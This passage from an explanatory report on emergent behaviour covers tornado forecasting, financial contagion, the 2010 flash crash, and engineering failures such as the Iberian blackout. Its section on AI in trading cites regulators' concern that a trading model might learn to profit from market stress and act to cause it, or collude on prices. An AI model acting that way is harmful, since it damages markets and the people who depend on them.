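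Without better evidence, forecasters can usually reduce false alarms only by missing more tornadoes. Detection and lead time both fell after 2011. Bewley and colleagues could not establish the cause but cite research suggesting that forecasters had begun to wait for stronger evidence before issuing a warning. Waiting would have prevented some false alarms, left more tornadoes without a warning and shortened the notice for others.

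The Warn-on-Forecast System is meant to give forecasters better evidence earlier. It feeds new observations into several simulations of the same storms, because small errors grow too fast for forecasters to rely on one run. It can therefore show that a storm is becoming more dangerous before strong rotation appears on radar. The National Severe Storms Laboratory, which developed the system, moved it to the Weather Service in 2025 as a demonstration. The laboratory's annual report, *2025 In a Flash*, describes how forecasters with access to the system alerted first responders in Carter County, Missouri, more than two hours before an EF3 tornado that March. One success chosen by the developer does not show how often similar alerts would be false.

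Kaufman and colleagues at the University of Kansas used the system to compare 41 supercells on the Great Plains, some of which had produced tornadoes and others only large hail. According to The Watchers' *Tornado warnings may soon arrive far earlier than they do today*, the highest values of wind shear or instability did not reliably separate the two groups. The tornado-producing storms tended to form in larger and longer-lasting areas of favourable air, especially air moving towards the storm in a corkscrew pattern. In several cases the signs appeared up to an hour ahead, so an hour is closer to the best result than to the typical one. The comparison also covers only storms that had already produced a tornado or large hail.

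### What lowers the number of deaths

The expected number of deaths from a possible tornado is roughly the chance that it forms, times the number of people in its path, times the chance that each of them dies. Nobody knows how to make a tornado less likely to form, but warnings, shelters and building standards can reduce the other two factors.

It is hard to measure how many lives tornado warnings save. NOAA told Bewley and colleagues that fewer than 1.5 per cent of tornadoes kill anyone, and that half of the deadly ones kill one person. The yearly total depends heavily on where a few tornadoes happen to go, so the 67 deaths that CNN's *Tornadoes Fast Facts* gives for 2025 are weak evidence on their own of how good the warnings were. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Weather Radar* cites an estimate that the national radar network is worth between $5.2 billion and $11.2 billion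 a year. That figure combines the value of reducing tornado deaths and injuries with the benefits of flash-flood warnings and safer aviation, so it doesn't show how many lives tornado warnings save either.

A warning also helps only if people act on it and have somewhere safe to go. Bewley and colleagues found that the Weather Service had no data on how the public responds to its messages. However, the agency did examine the public's response in Joplin, Missouri, when it reviewed the May 2011 tornado that killed about 160 people there. Many residents told interviewers they had heard sirens so often that they no longer took them seriously, and most waited for further confirmation before taking shelter. This suggests that false alarms can lead to deaths, though interviews with survivors of one disaster can't show how large the effect is.

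Smaller warning areas can reduce the number of false alarms each person receives. Until October 2007 the Weather Service warned whole counties, and since then it has outlined the area in the storm's likely path. The national false alarm ratio fell only from about 76 to 73 per cent between the decade before 2007 and the decade after (Claims Journal, 2017). But this ratio is the share of warnings that were false, regardless of how many people each one covered. If a false warning covers half a county instead of all of it, people in the other half avoid a false alarm, but the ratio stays the same.

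Shelters and stronger buildings protect people even if they ignore a warning or never receive one. Winds that a well-built house can survive may overturn a mobile home, so its residents are at much greater risk. US federal guidance calls for safe rooms that can withstand winds of 250 miles per hour. The city of Moore, Oklahoma, has required new houses to withstand 135 miles per hour since 2014. That is the top of the EF2 range, and about 97 per cent of tornadoes are no stronger. A house built to that standard could still fail in the tornadoes that cause most deaths, but it may survive near the edges of the path, where even a violent tornado has weaker winds. The Weather Service can recommend such measures but, as NOAA points out, has no power to require a storm shelter in every home.

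### Forecasts that leave out the molecules

Forecasters work with macro variables such as temperature, pressure and wind speed. Neither these forecasts nor the precautions require anyone to calculate how individual air molecules move. Even the Warn-on-Forecast simulations divide the atmosphere into boxes kilometres wide and describe each box with a few macro variables. Bedau's definition of weak emergence requires simulation, but in practice the simulation can start well above the lowest level.

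Forecasters can sometimes predict tornadoes without simulation. Halbert (2026) recounts the first successful tornado forecast, made in 1948, in the university lecture *Supercell Tornadogenesis*. A tornado struck Tinker Air Force Base in Oklahoma on 20 March. Five days later, two of the base's meteorologists, Ernest Fawbush and Robert Miller, noticed a similar weather pattern and predicted another tornado, which hit the base that evening. They relied on a record of the conditions in which tornadoes had appeared, without a detailed theory of how tornadoes form.

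Forecasters still have to find out which macro variables are useful. Wolff and colleagues examined all 89 "tornado emergencies", the highest level of warning, that the Weather Service issued under its current system from 2014 to 2023. Training material suggests two thresholds for issuing one: a rotation speed of at least 70 knots on radar, and a score of at least 6 on an index of how favourable the surrounding air is for tornadoes. About 62 per cent of the emergencies met the radar threshold, but only 11 per cent of those with usable data met the index threshold. Trainers formally introduced these exact thresholds only in December 2022, so forecasters were not disobeying them for most of the period. Even so, 70 per cent of the emergencies were for tornadoes of EF3 or above. In 91 per cent of cases the radar had already picked up debris, which is direct evidence of a tornado, whereas the index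 only describes conditions across the region.

### The same vortex over empty land

A tornado that cuts a path 10 miles long and 200 yards wide covers a little over one square mile. About six people would live in that path in farmland with five people per square mile, compared with about 3,400 in a city with 3,000 people per square mile. Over uninhabited land, the same tornado would harm nobody, and its emergence would be benign by this report's definition. To judge whether an emergent behaviour is hazardous, an overseer therefore needs to know who and what it could reach, as well as its physics.

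A tornado's official strength rating depends partly on what it hits, because meteorologists infer wind speed from damage. A violent tornado that crosses open fields may get a low rating because there is nothing to destroy. The finding that strong tornadoes cause most deaths is therefore slightly circular, since a tornado that hits a town is more likely both to kill people and to get a high rating.

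Forecasters disagree about whether the number of people exposed to a tornado should affect warnings. Wolff and colleagues report that older training material included an instruction to consider whether a tornado was approaching a population centre, while newer material leaves this out. The forecast office in Jackson, Mississippi, avoids considering population density because so many people in its region live in the countryside. A family on an isolated farm faces the same danger from a given tornado as a family in a city, so it needs a warning just as much. Population matters more when officials decide where to send ambulances or build public shelters.

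Tornado forecasting is a less useful model for systems made up of people, because air does not react to forecasts. A tornado watch can change who is in danger, and if everyone fled by car, a traffic jam could leave more people in the tornado's path. But the watch does not change how the storm develops. By contrast, depositors who hear a forecast that their bank will fail may withdraw their money and cause it to fail.

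## Financial crises: how prudent acts add up to collapse

Banks, like their depositors, can do harm by being careful. A bank that has lost money can make itself safer by selling assets and repaying debt, and its supervisor will often want it to. But its sales push prices down, so every other bank that holds the same assets loses money too.

### The leverage spiral

A bank's equity is what it owns minus what it owes, and its leverage is its assets divided by its equity. Suppose a bank has assets of 100 and debts of 96, so its equity is 4 and its leverage is 25. If the assets lose 1 per cent of their value, its equity falls to 3 and its leverage rises to 33. To return to leverage of 25, the bank must cut its assets from 99 to 75, so a loss of 1 leads it to sell 24.

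If other banks do the same, their combined sales lower the price again. The table follows one bank through two rounds, assuming the first round of selling cuts the price by another 1 per cent.

| | Assets | Debts | Equity | Leverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 | 96 | 4 | 25 |
| The price falls 1 per cent | 99 | 96 | 3 | 33 |
| The bank sells 24 | 75 | 72 | 3 | 25 |
| The price falls another 1 per cent | 74.25 | 72 | 2.25 | 33 |
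| The bank sells 18 | 56.25 | 54 | 2.25 | 25 |

An inspector who visited after each sale would find leverage of 25 every time.

Whether the spiral stops depends on how far the sales move the price. If the first round lowered it by only half a per cent, the banks would next sell about half as large a share of their assets, and the rounds would shrink until the price had fallen by about 2 per cent in total. If each round lowered the price by as much as the fall that triggered it, the rounds would not shrink, and the banks would keep selling until somebody else started to buy.

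After a price fall of x, a bank with leverage L has to sell a share (L − 1)x of its original assets. At a leverage of 10, a 1 per cent fall leads to sales of 9 rather than 24. The same arithmetic works in reverse during a boom, when a 1 per cent rise takes the first bank's equity from 4 to 5. The bank can then borrow to buy another 24 of assets, which pushes prices up further and leaves more to sell later.

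Instead of selling assets, the bank could raise 1 from shareholders after the first loss, restoring its assets to 100 and its equity to 4. But few investors want new bank shares in a crisis, and existing owners may resist because much of the benefit goes to the bank's lenders.

### The crisis of 2007 to 2009

American house prices began to fall in 2006, and securities backed by mortgages lost value as borrowers defaulted. Many of the firms that held them had very little equity. At the end of 2007, the investment bank Lehman Brothers had assets worth about 31 times its equity, so a fall of just over 3 per cent in their value would have wiped out that equity.

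Troubled banks harmed others by defaulting on loans, selling assets cheaply in "fire sales" and hoarding cash. Haldane and May argue in *Systemic risk in banking ecosystems* that the defaults probably mattered less than the fire sales. When a bank defaults, its creditors share the loss, so the shock weakens as it spreads. A fire sale lowers the price for everyone who holds the asset, and the shock grows as more banks fail.

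Cash hoarding doesn't weaken as it spreads from bank to bank. A bank worried about running short of cash stops renewing its short-term loans to other banks, which then protect themselves in the same way. The British mortgage lender Northern Rock had few American mortgages, but it relied on money markets for much of its funding. When that funding dried up in 2007, it had to ask the Bank of England for help, and its depositors then queued to withdraw their savings.

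Lehman's bankruptcy on 15 September 2008 shows how a small direct loss can start a much larger run. The Reserve Primary Fund, an investment fund that many Americans treated like a bank account, held $785 million of Lehman's debt, a little over 1 per cent of its assets. The next day it announced that its shares were worth 97 cents instead of a dollar. Investors then pulled money out of similar funds, including ones that had never lent to Lehman, and those funds cut back lending to banks and ordinary companies. Governments and central banks, which could buy when others had to sell, eventually stopped the crisis by guaranteeing debts, buying assets, lending freely and putting new equity into banks.

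Few people in finance had expected this, partly because of the theory they used to price complex securities. Haldane and May point out that the theory implicitly assumed that trading has no feedback on the market. They also estimate that claims on other financial firms made up perhaps two-thirds of the growth in banks' balance sheets over recent decades, so the links between banks had multiplied, but the theory did not include them.

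Diversification added to the danger, and Haldane and May use a simple model to explain how. Suppose there are two banks and two unrelated types of asset, and each asset has a 1 in 100 chance of losing enough to ruin a bank that owns nothing else. If each bank holds a different asset, the chance that both banks fail is 1 in 10,000. If each bank instead splits its holdings equally between the two assets, its own chance of failing drops from 1 in 100 to 1 in 5,000. But the banks now hold the same assets, so they fail together, and the chance that both fail has doubled. With five banks and five assets, spreading holdings equally makes the chance that all the banks fail 26 times as high as when each holds a different asset.

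Fewer banks fail on average when they diversify, so the model is an argument against diversification only if losing every bank at once is far worse than losing them one at a time. It usually is, because healthy banks can take over a failed bank's customers. The assets in the model are also unrelated, whereas mortgages from different parts of the United States defaulted together.

### Dense links and the size of the shock

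*Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks* (Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi, 2015) showed that lending between banks can make the system safer or more fragile, depending on the size of the loss. Economists had disagreed for years about which effect to expect. Some argued that a bank with many creditors spreads its losses thinly, others that more links give losses more ways to spread.

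In their model, each of n banks normally earns a and must first pay v to depositors and others with a prior claim. It therefore has a − v to spare before it repays other banks. One bank then suffers a loss. The critical size of that loss is

n(a − v),

which is the spare money of all the banks put together. The result assumes that the debts between banks are large and that a failing bank recovers nothing by selling its investments early.

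For example, if ten banks each have 2 to spare, the threshold is 20. The banks could form a ring, where each owes money to only one other, or a complete network, where each owes equal amounts to all nine others. They could also form two separate groups of five, with equal debts inside each group and none between them.

| Loss at one bank | Defaults in the complete network | Defaults in the ring | Defaults in two separate groups |
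|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 1 | 7 | 5 |
| 25 | 10 | 10 | 5 |

When one bank loses 15, it covers 2 itself and fails to repay 13. In the complete network, its nine creditors lose about 1.4 each, and none defaults because each can absorb 2. In the ring, a single creditor takes the whole 13, absorbs 2 and passes on 11, and so on until seven banks have defaulted. When the loss is 25, each of the nine creditors in the complete network loses more than 2, so they all default. Splitting the banks into separate groups confines the damage to five of them.

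Separating banks into groups leaves depositors with more of the loss, which the number of defaults doesn't reflect. When one bank loses 25, the complete network uses up all 20 of the banks' spare money, and that bank's depositors lose the other 5. With separate groups, only 10 of spare money is available, so the depositors lose 15. Acemoglu and colleagues treat the depositors' prior claims as a second shock absorber. In practice, a government that insures deposits would cover much of this loss.

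Inspecting a single bank cannot establish which side of the threshold the system is on, because that depends on the banks' total spare money, the pattern of debts and the size of the loss. All ten banks in the example have the same spare money. The bank whose failure would do most damage is not necessarily the largest. For large losses, Acemoglu and colleagues measure each bank's distance from the stricken bank by following debts. Each move goes from a bank to one of its debtors, chosen at random, with those that owe it more being more likely to be chosen. The distance is the average number of moves needed to reach the stricken bank, and banks within a certain distance default.

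The banks have little reason to fix this themselves. In the working-paper version, Acemoglu and colleagues found that banks consider how their risks affect their immediate creditors but not the rest of the network.

These results are theoretical, and real networks are messier. When Haldane and May applied ideas from ecology and epidemics to banks, the physicist Neil Johnson objected that such models need rigorous statistical testing before anyone bases policy on them. According to Scientific American's *Can ecological models explain global financial markets--and make them more stable?*, he asked whether people would fly in a paper plane scaled up to the size of a 747. His criticism applies most strongly to exact thresholds. The conclusion that sharing losses protects creditors only while they can afford their shares depends much less on the details of the models.

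### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

The crisis of 2008 took more than a year to unfold, but US share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour on 6 May 2010. The official account is *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*, written by staff of the CFTC and SEC, the agencies that regulate American futures and share trading.

Traders were already nervous that afternoon, and there were fewer buyers than usual. At 2:32 p.m. in New York, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in shares it owned. An E-mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. The program was set to sell contracts equal to 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

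That rule makes sense if heavy trading means there are plenty of buyers. But many of the early buyers were high-frequency traders, firms that use computers to trade within fractions of a second and rarely hold anything for long. They soon began selling the contracts to one another. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* quotes the agencies' finding that in about 15 seconds these firms traded over 27,000 contracts while adding only about 200 to their holdings. This trading counted as volume, so it let the program sell faster even though hardly any new buyers had arrived.

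By 2:45:28 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts, and orders to buy had shrunk to less than 1 per cent of their morning level. The exchange's computers then paused trading for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed, and by 3:08 the E-mini had nearly returned to its earlier level.

The fall had meanwhile spread to shares, because traders who bought cheap E-minis sold shares at the same time to lock in a profit. Over 20,000 trades took place at prices that differed by at least 60 per cent from those a few minutes earlier. CME Group, which runs the E-mini market, reports that shares in the consulting firm Accenture traded at one cent.

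The Dow Jones index probably fell closer to 600 points in the sudden part of the crash, although people often describe a drop of about 1,000 points in four and a half minutes, as Fortune (2016) does. The larger figure seems to include losses from earlier in the day. According to preliminary slides by the SEC and CFTC, the Dow was already down 3.9 per cent by 2:40 and was down 9.2 per cent at its low between 2:45 and 2:47.

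In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues used confidential records of every E-mini trade to check whether high-frequency traders had behaved unusually. They identified 16 such accounts from the three days before the crash and measured how each second's change in their holdings related to changes in price. The relationship did not change when prices collapsed, so monitoring these traders for unusual behaviour would have revealed little. They never held more than about 4,000 contracts between them on any of the four days, and slower intermediaries never held more than 1,500, so the two groups together could not have absorbed an order for 75,000.

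Shortly before the trading pause, high-frequency traders rapidly sold about 2,000 contracts they had bought earlier, and the price dropped further. In a 2014 version of the study, Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that these traders did not cause the crash but contributed to it by trading ahead of slower participants.

The cause is still in dispute. In 2015 the US government charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from his home near London, with spoofing, or placing orders he intended to cancel in order to mislead other traders. Nautilus reports that the CFTC said his activity "directly contributed" to the crash. He later pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud, but the plea doesn't settle how much his orders moved the market that afternoon. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in another paper called *The Flash Crash*, examined the trading in finer detail and thought it highly unlikely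 that he had caused the collapse. Like the two agencies, they blamed the large sell order and the state of the market.

In a third paper of that name, Menkveld and Yueshen point to a breakdown in the links between markets. Normally, traders buy a share on the exchange where it is cheaper and sell it where it is dearer until the prices match. According to INSEAD Knowledge, they found that prices had drifted apart across exchanges just before the crash, and that the shares where this happened first also crashed first. A large seller could then reach only the buyers in one market. They call their evidence suggestive, since the breakdown may have been an early symptom of the crash as well as a cause.

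These explanations are compatible. The same company had earlier sold as many contracts using methods that took account of price and time, and the first 75,000 took more than five hours. So the size of the order alone was not enough to cause a crash. The way the program sold, the thin market and the reactions of other traders all seem to have mattered, and there may be no single culprit.

### Supervising the system as well as the banks

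Before 2008, supervisors concentrated on the soundness of each bank. May and Arinaminpathy (2009), in *Systemic risk*, complained that banks' methods of managing their own risks had grown more complex without a matching increase in attention to the financial system as a whole. Since then, most large economies have adopted macroprudential policy, which aims to keep that system stable. Britain gave the job to a committee of the Bank of England, and the United States created a council of regulators.

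Moving from protecting each bank to protecting the whole system changes what a supervisor should ask of a weak bank. Hanson, Kashyap and Stein (2011), in *A Macroprudential Approach to Financial Regulation*, explain this with a bank that can reach its target, assets of 25 times its equity, by either raising 1 in new equity or selling 24 of assets. A supervisor concerned only with the bank will accept either, but one concerned with the system will want it to raise the equity. In 2009 US officials tested 19 large banks against the same deep recession and told ten of them to raise about $75 billion in total. Because the officials demanded a sum of money rather than a ratio, the banks could not comply by shrinking.

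A countercyclical buffer is extra equity that banks must build up during a credit boom and may run down in a slump. Under international rules agreed in 2010, it normally goes up to 2.5 per cent of a bank's assets, weighted by their riskiness. Suppose, ignoring the weights, that a regulator requires equity of 4 per cent of assets in good times and 3 per cent in bad. After the first price fall, the bank in the leverage example has equity of 3 and assets of 99, just above 3 per cent, so the rules no longer force it to sell. It may still sell if its lenders still expect 4 per cent.

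Some of the best evidence comes from Spain, which from 2000 required its banks to set aside extra reserves in good years. Jiménez, Ongena and colleagues (2017), in *Macroprudential Policy, Countercyclical Bank Capital Buffers, and Credit Supply*, compared banks that entered the crisis with different reserves. An extra percentage point of reserves raised a bank's credit to firms by about 9 percentage points and those firms' employment by about 6. Spain still had a severe banking crisis and needed European loans to rescue its banks, so the reserves helped but were much too small.

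Ordinary stress tests put every bank through the same imagined recession but mostly leave out how each bank's response affects the others. The Bank of England tried to include these effects in an exercise it completed in 2024 with about 50 firms, including insurers, pension funds and hedge funds. The firms first described what they would do in a market shock, then revised their plans after learning how the others' actions had changed conditions. Some funds had counted on borrowing from banks that did not plan to lend to them, a mismatch that could be found only by comparing both sides' plans.

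Critics object that strict rules for banks push risk elsewhere. Aiyar, Calomiris and Wieladek (2014), in *Does Macro-Prudential Regulation Leak?*, found that when British regulators raised the equity requirements of individual banks, those banks cut their lending. Branches of foreign banks, which the requirements did not cover, offset about a third of the reduction by lending more. Firms other than banks now hold about half of the world's financial assets. Some of these firms are safer owners than banks, since a pension fund that has not borrowed can wait for prices to recover.

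Other non-banks also borrow heavily, so they are subject to the same leverage spiral as banks. In September 2022, British government bond prices fell sharply after the government announced large tax cuts. Many pension funds had borrowed money to increase their holdings of these bonds. As prices fell, their lenders demanded more collateral, and the funds sold bonds to provide it, which pushed prices down further. The Bank of England had to buy £19.3 billion of bonds. Neither the bonds nor the funds would have seemed an obvious danger, since the bonds were among the safest assets in Britain and the funds were trying to match their pension obligations.

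### Similar AI models in trading and credit

In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee raised concerns in *Financial Stability in Focus* that AI models could make financial firms behave more alike. If many lenders relied on models with the same weakness, they could all underestimate the same risk and lend too much, as happened with mortgages before 2008. Investment firms with similar models could take similar positions and then sell at the same time. The committee also raised the possibility that a trading model might learn that it profits from market stress and act to cause it, much as some pricing algorithms have learned to keep prices high without instructions to collude.

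In 2024 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates regulators from the major economies, listed similar behaviour by market participants and dependence on a few AI suppliers among its main concerns. Its October 2025 report found that most authorities were at an early stage of monitoring AI. They lacked common definitions and comparable data, and struggled to tell how much a firm depended on any one supplier.

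These bodies were describing possible harms, not a crisis that AI had already caused. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, British financial firms said that only 2 per cent of their uses of AI involved fully autonomous decisions. That share may well have risen as AI agents have improved. The survey also found that three companies accounted for 44 per cent of the outside model suppliers that firms named.

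Experiments suggest that AI models may reduce one type of herding. Hansen and Lee (2025), two economists in the US Federal Reserve system, gave language models a trading task from earlier laboratory studies of people. Each trader receives private information and sees what others have done. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, they report that the models relied more on their own information than people had, and followed the crowd less. However, when explicitly instructed to maximise profit, the models could be led to herd when herding was profitable.

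If a hundred funds use the same model and receive the same news, they may all sell in the same second, even without copying one another. Hansen and Lee's task gave traders different private information, so it does not rule this out. A supervisor could test for it by giving many firms' models the same market shock and adding up the sales. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee urged the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority to run stress tests designed for AI.

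## Accidents in systems whose components all work

Engineers can specify and test a component far more exactly than a supervisor can specify a bank. Engineered systems still have accidents in which all or nearly all components work as designed.

### Missing interactions and missing requirements

Rushby's example of components A, B and C shows how this can happen: a property P that A and B provably deliver together can fail once C joins them, even if C works correctly. In logical notation,

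A‖B ⊢ P and A‖C ⊢ Q, but A‖B‖C ⊬ P,

where Q is the property that A and C deliver together, ‖ means "running together with" and ⊢ means "provably has the property". The proof of P covered a world without C. To extend it, the engineers would have to prove that nothing C does can disturb A and B, and this kind of work grows quickly. Twenty components form 190 pairs but more than a million groups of two or more.

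Rushby traces such failures to interactions that nobody considered and requirements that nobody thought to state. An overlooked interaction contributed to the collision of a Russian airliner and a cargo jet over Überlingen, Germany, on 1 July 2002. Both aircraft carried collision-avoidance units, which coordinate to direct one crew to climb and the other to descend. Either these units or an air traffic controller can keep two aircraft apart, provided both crews follow the same source. That night the controller told the Russian crew to descend. Seven seconds later, the units directed the Russian crew to climb and the cargo crew to descend. The Russian crew followed the controller and the cargo crew followed their unit, so both aircraft descended and collided. All 71 people on board the two aircraft died.

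The collision-avoidance units worked, but maintenance had disabled part of the controller's warning system and his main telephone lines, and he was doing two people's jobs. Two Japanese airliners had nearly collided in January 2001 after a similar conflict of instructions, so the interaction was not entirely unforeseen. Pilots must now follow the unit even if a controller contradicts it.

London's Millennium Bridge is an example of a missing requirement. Design standards of the time concentrated on vertical vibration, and nobody had required the bridge to stay still sideways under a walking crowd. When it opened in June 2000, the small sideways push in each footstep made the deck sway. People adjusted their steps to keep their balance, which made them push harder in time with the sway. Tests later showed that about 160 people walking on one span were enough to start the swaying. Nobody was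 hurt, but the bridge stayed shut for most of two years while engineers fitted dampers.

Requirements like this are easy to miss because they concern the whole system, and the people who design the parts may have no terms for them. Rushby gives the example of a self-driving car, where the concept of a collision does not apply to the brakes or the steering alone. *Understanding Emergent Behaviour within the Economic Infrastructure System-of-Systems* (Carhart, Pregnolato and Rosenberg, 2020) describes a 2019 disruption at London's Victoria and London Bridge stations in which every component operated within its own rules. Backup systems did not start, apparently because the power supply had not failed badly enough to trigger them.

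### Misbehaviour in computer systems

In the 2006 conference paper *Emergent (mis)behavior vs. complex software systems*, Mogul wanted engineers to classify such failures so that they could learn to recognise them. His catalogue includes six kinds.

| Misbehaviour | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Thrashing | A system spends its time switching between tasks instead of doing them | Programs that need more memory than a computer has keep it busy moving data to and from the disk |
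| Unwanted synchronisation | Parts that should act independently act together | Routers send their updates in one burst |
| Unwanted oscillation | Feedback drives a system back and forth | Traffic moves to the emptier of two routes, fills it and moves back |
| Deadlock | Parts wait for one another for ever | The two types of booking program |
| Livelock | Parts keep reacting to one another and get nowhere | Two people in a corridor keep stepping aside in the same direction |
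| Phase change | A small change in load or design abruptly alters the behaviour of the whole | One extra router synchronises a whole network |

Routers, the computers that direct traffic on the internet, can synchronise without anybody intending it. In the early 1990s, many of them sent their neighbours updates at regular intervals about which routes were open. Floyd and Jacobson (1994), in *The Synchronization of Periodic Routing Messages*, investigated why data travelling between Berkeley and MIT went missing every 90 seconds. Routers along the way were all sending updates at once and could not forward data while they did so.

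The cause was that each router restarted its timer only after sending its update and handling any updates that arrived in the meantime. Suppose each update takes 0.1 seconds to handle and the timer runs for 120 seconds. A router on its own then sends an update every 120.1 seconds. If five routers send at the same moment, each has five updates to handle, so all five restart their timers half a second later and send every 120.5 seconds. Relative to a lone router, the group therefore sends 0.4 seconds later each round. If a lone router starts out sending 6 seconds after the group, they send at the same time after 15 rounds, or about half an hour. That router then restarts its timer with the others, and the group of six drifts faster still.

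Random variation in the timers can break up a group, because a router whose timer runs out early enough will finish before the others start. Floyd and Jacobson found that the switch between the two outcomes is abrupt, and that adding a single router could turn completely unsynchronised traffic into synchronised traffic. They recommended varying each timer at random by up to half its length. Lecture slides from the University of Michigan note that this explanation was hard to test on a real network because too many things vary at once, so the evidence comes largely from simulation.

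Some readers doubted that such failures need their own name. Gomez (2009), in *11/3 Reviews*, a set of student reviews from Brown University, argued that a software architect generally has a view of the whole system, so an architect who fails to predict its behaviour has simply built a buggy system. That is fair for a program with one architect, but the routers belonged to many organisations, and nobody looking at one router would have found anything wrong with it.

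### The Iberian blackout

An electricity grid has no single designer either. On 28 April 2025, more than 50 million people in Spain and Portugal lost power, some of them for 16 hours. A panel of 49 experts convened by ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's grid operators, published its final report in March 2026.

The blackout began with high voltage. Voltage rises when the grid has a surplus of reactive power, which is energy that flows back and forth between the grid and connected equipment without doing any work on average. Lightly loaded lines produce reactive power. Large coils called shunt reactors absorb it, as do power stations that are set to do so.

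In the half hour before the collapse, power on the grid twice began to swing back and forth. Spanish operators reduced exports to France. *Effect of Transmission Line Switching on Damping of Interarea Modes* (2026) reports that they also connected 11 more lines. The swings died down, but each line now carried less power, so the grid had more surplus reactive power and the voltage rose. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* gives the sequence from the panel's report.

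| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03 to 12:08 | First swings, which the panel traced to equipment in southern Spain |
| 12:19 to 12:22 | Slower swings between large areas of Europe's grid |
| From 12:32:00 | Voltage rises; large renewable plants cut their output by about 500 megawatts |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects 355 megawatts of generation |
| 12:33:16 | 727 megawatts disconnect near Badajoz |
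| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Another 928 megawatts disconnect across several provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France disconnects and the grid collapses |

Many wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed ratio to their output, whatever the voltage. Albustami and Taha (2025) calculate in *The Iberian Blackout* that when these plants cut their output by 500 megawatts, they also stopped absorbing about 100 megavars. The plants behind the Granada transformer had been absorbing another 165 megavars. Each time plants disconnected, the grid lost more of this absorption and the voltage rose at other plants, until their protective devices disconnected them too.

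The operators still had shunt reactors in reserve, including some they had disconnected minutes earlier, when the swings briefly pulled the voltage down. But they had to switch the reactors by hand, and the panel concluded that manual control was too slow for the last 38 seconds.

| Who or what | Action | Within the rules? |
|---|---|---|
| Grid operators | Damped the swings, which raised the voltage | Yes: they followed an agreed protocol, and the voltage stayed in its permitted range |
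| Large renewable plants | Absorbed reactive power in a fixed ratio to output | Yes, in general: Spanish rules provided for this |
| Some conventional plants | Absorbed less reactive power than the operator asked for | No, unless they had exemptions |
| Protective devices at many plants | Disconnected too early or without a delay | Often not |
| Automatic load shedding | Cut off customers as the grid's frequency fell | Yes, but it addresses a shortage of generation, and cutting demand can raise the voltage |

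So the blackout did involve some faults. But *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), the slides from ENTSO-E's press briefing, also identifies gaps in the rules. No rule set how quickly conventional plants had to respond to changes in voltage. Spain also allowed its 400-kilovolt grid to reach 435 kilovolts on occasion, while some plants had to stay connected only up to 435. If a plant disconnected when the grid reached that voltage, both would have been within the rules.

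Operators watching the grid's main voltage would not have had a clear warning. The voltage at Granada was 417.9 kilovolts just before the transformer disconnected, below even Portugal's stricter limit of 420. Protective devices often measure the voltage on the plant's side of a transformer, which operators may not see. The high voltage in Spain did not count as a violation on Europe's scale for classifying incidents. A violation had to last more than 30 seconds, and the voltage was too high for only 16, according to a section of the final report reprinted in *INFORME FINAL SOBRE EL APAGÓN DEL 28-04-2025 EN ESPAÑA Y PORTUGAL (ENTSO-E)* (2026).

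Bialek (2026), in *The 2025 Iberian Blackout*, identifies the direct cause as an unexpected interaction between the swings and voltage stability, made worse by inadequate voltage control. This fits Rushby's first diagnosis well, but his idea of a requirement that nobody thought of fits less well, because the Spanish grid operator had already noticed that renewable plants should help control voltage and was waiting for regulators to approve the change (UKERC, *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout*, 2026).

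That operator, Red Eléctrica (2025), argued that the events went far beyond the "N-1" criterion, under which a grid must survive the loss of any one element. They did, but this also shows a weakness of the criterion, which covers only one failure at a time. Some facts are still disputed or unknown. EPRI, in a note sponsored by two Spanish power companies, says that fewer plants were scheduled to control voltage that day than on any other day of 2025. WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal on 28 April* (2026) quotes the panel's caution that it lacked data on some early disconnections.

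### Are some accidents inevitable?

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that systems combining interactive complexity with tight coupling are bound to have accidents, however well people run them. He called these accidents "normal" because they are built into the system, though they may be rare. Interactive complexity means that parts can affect one another in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot readily see. Tight coupling means that a failure spreads before anyone can step in. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple, while a university is complex but loosely coupled, so its staff have time to fix problems. Perrow thought nuclear power stations had both features, and he wanted them closed.

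Perrow also argued that better management would not solve the problem. People on the spot in a complex system need freedom to work out what is going wrong, but if the system is also tightly coupled, they need to follow central orders at once. He believed that no organisation could meet both needs.

The Iberian grid had both features, since a cure for one problem caused another and the final cascade was too fast for the operators to stop. It is much less clear that the blackout was inevitable. The panel's simulations showed that more capacity to absorb reactive power could have prevented the cascade, and the remedies it recommends use existing technology. Rouco Rodríguez, Echavarren Cerezo and Lobato Miguélez, in *The prologue of the Iberian Peninsula blackout on 28th April 2025*, also found warning signs in the preceding week, when there were uncontrolled changes in voltage. A defender of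 Perrow could reply that if engineers had prevented this accident, some other combination of events would eventually have caused one. That may be true, but no record of accidents could disprove it.

Perrow admitted that he had placed industries on his chart by personal judgement, because nobody had a reliable way to measure complexity or coupling. Andrew Hopkins, in *The limits of normal accident theory* (1999), argued that these terms are too ill-defined to test and that the theory covers very few accidents. He thought ordinary management failures could explain even Perrow's main example, the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Frederick Wolf tried to test the theory, and reported in 2001 that American oil refineries with more complex processes had more accidental chemical releases. This partly supports Perrow, although a more complex refinery may simply have more equipment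 that can leak.

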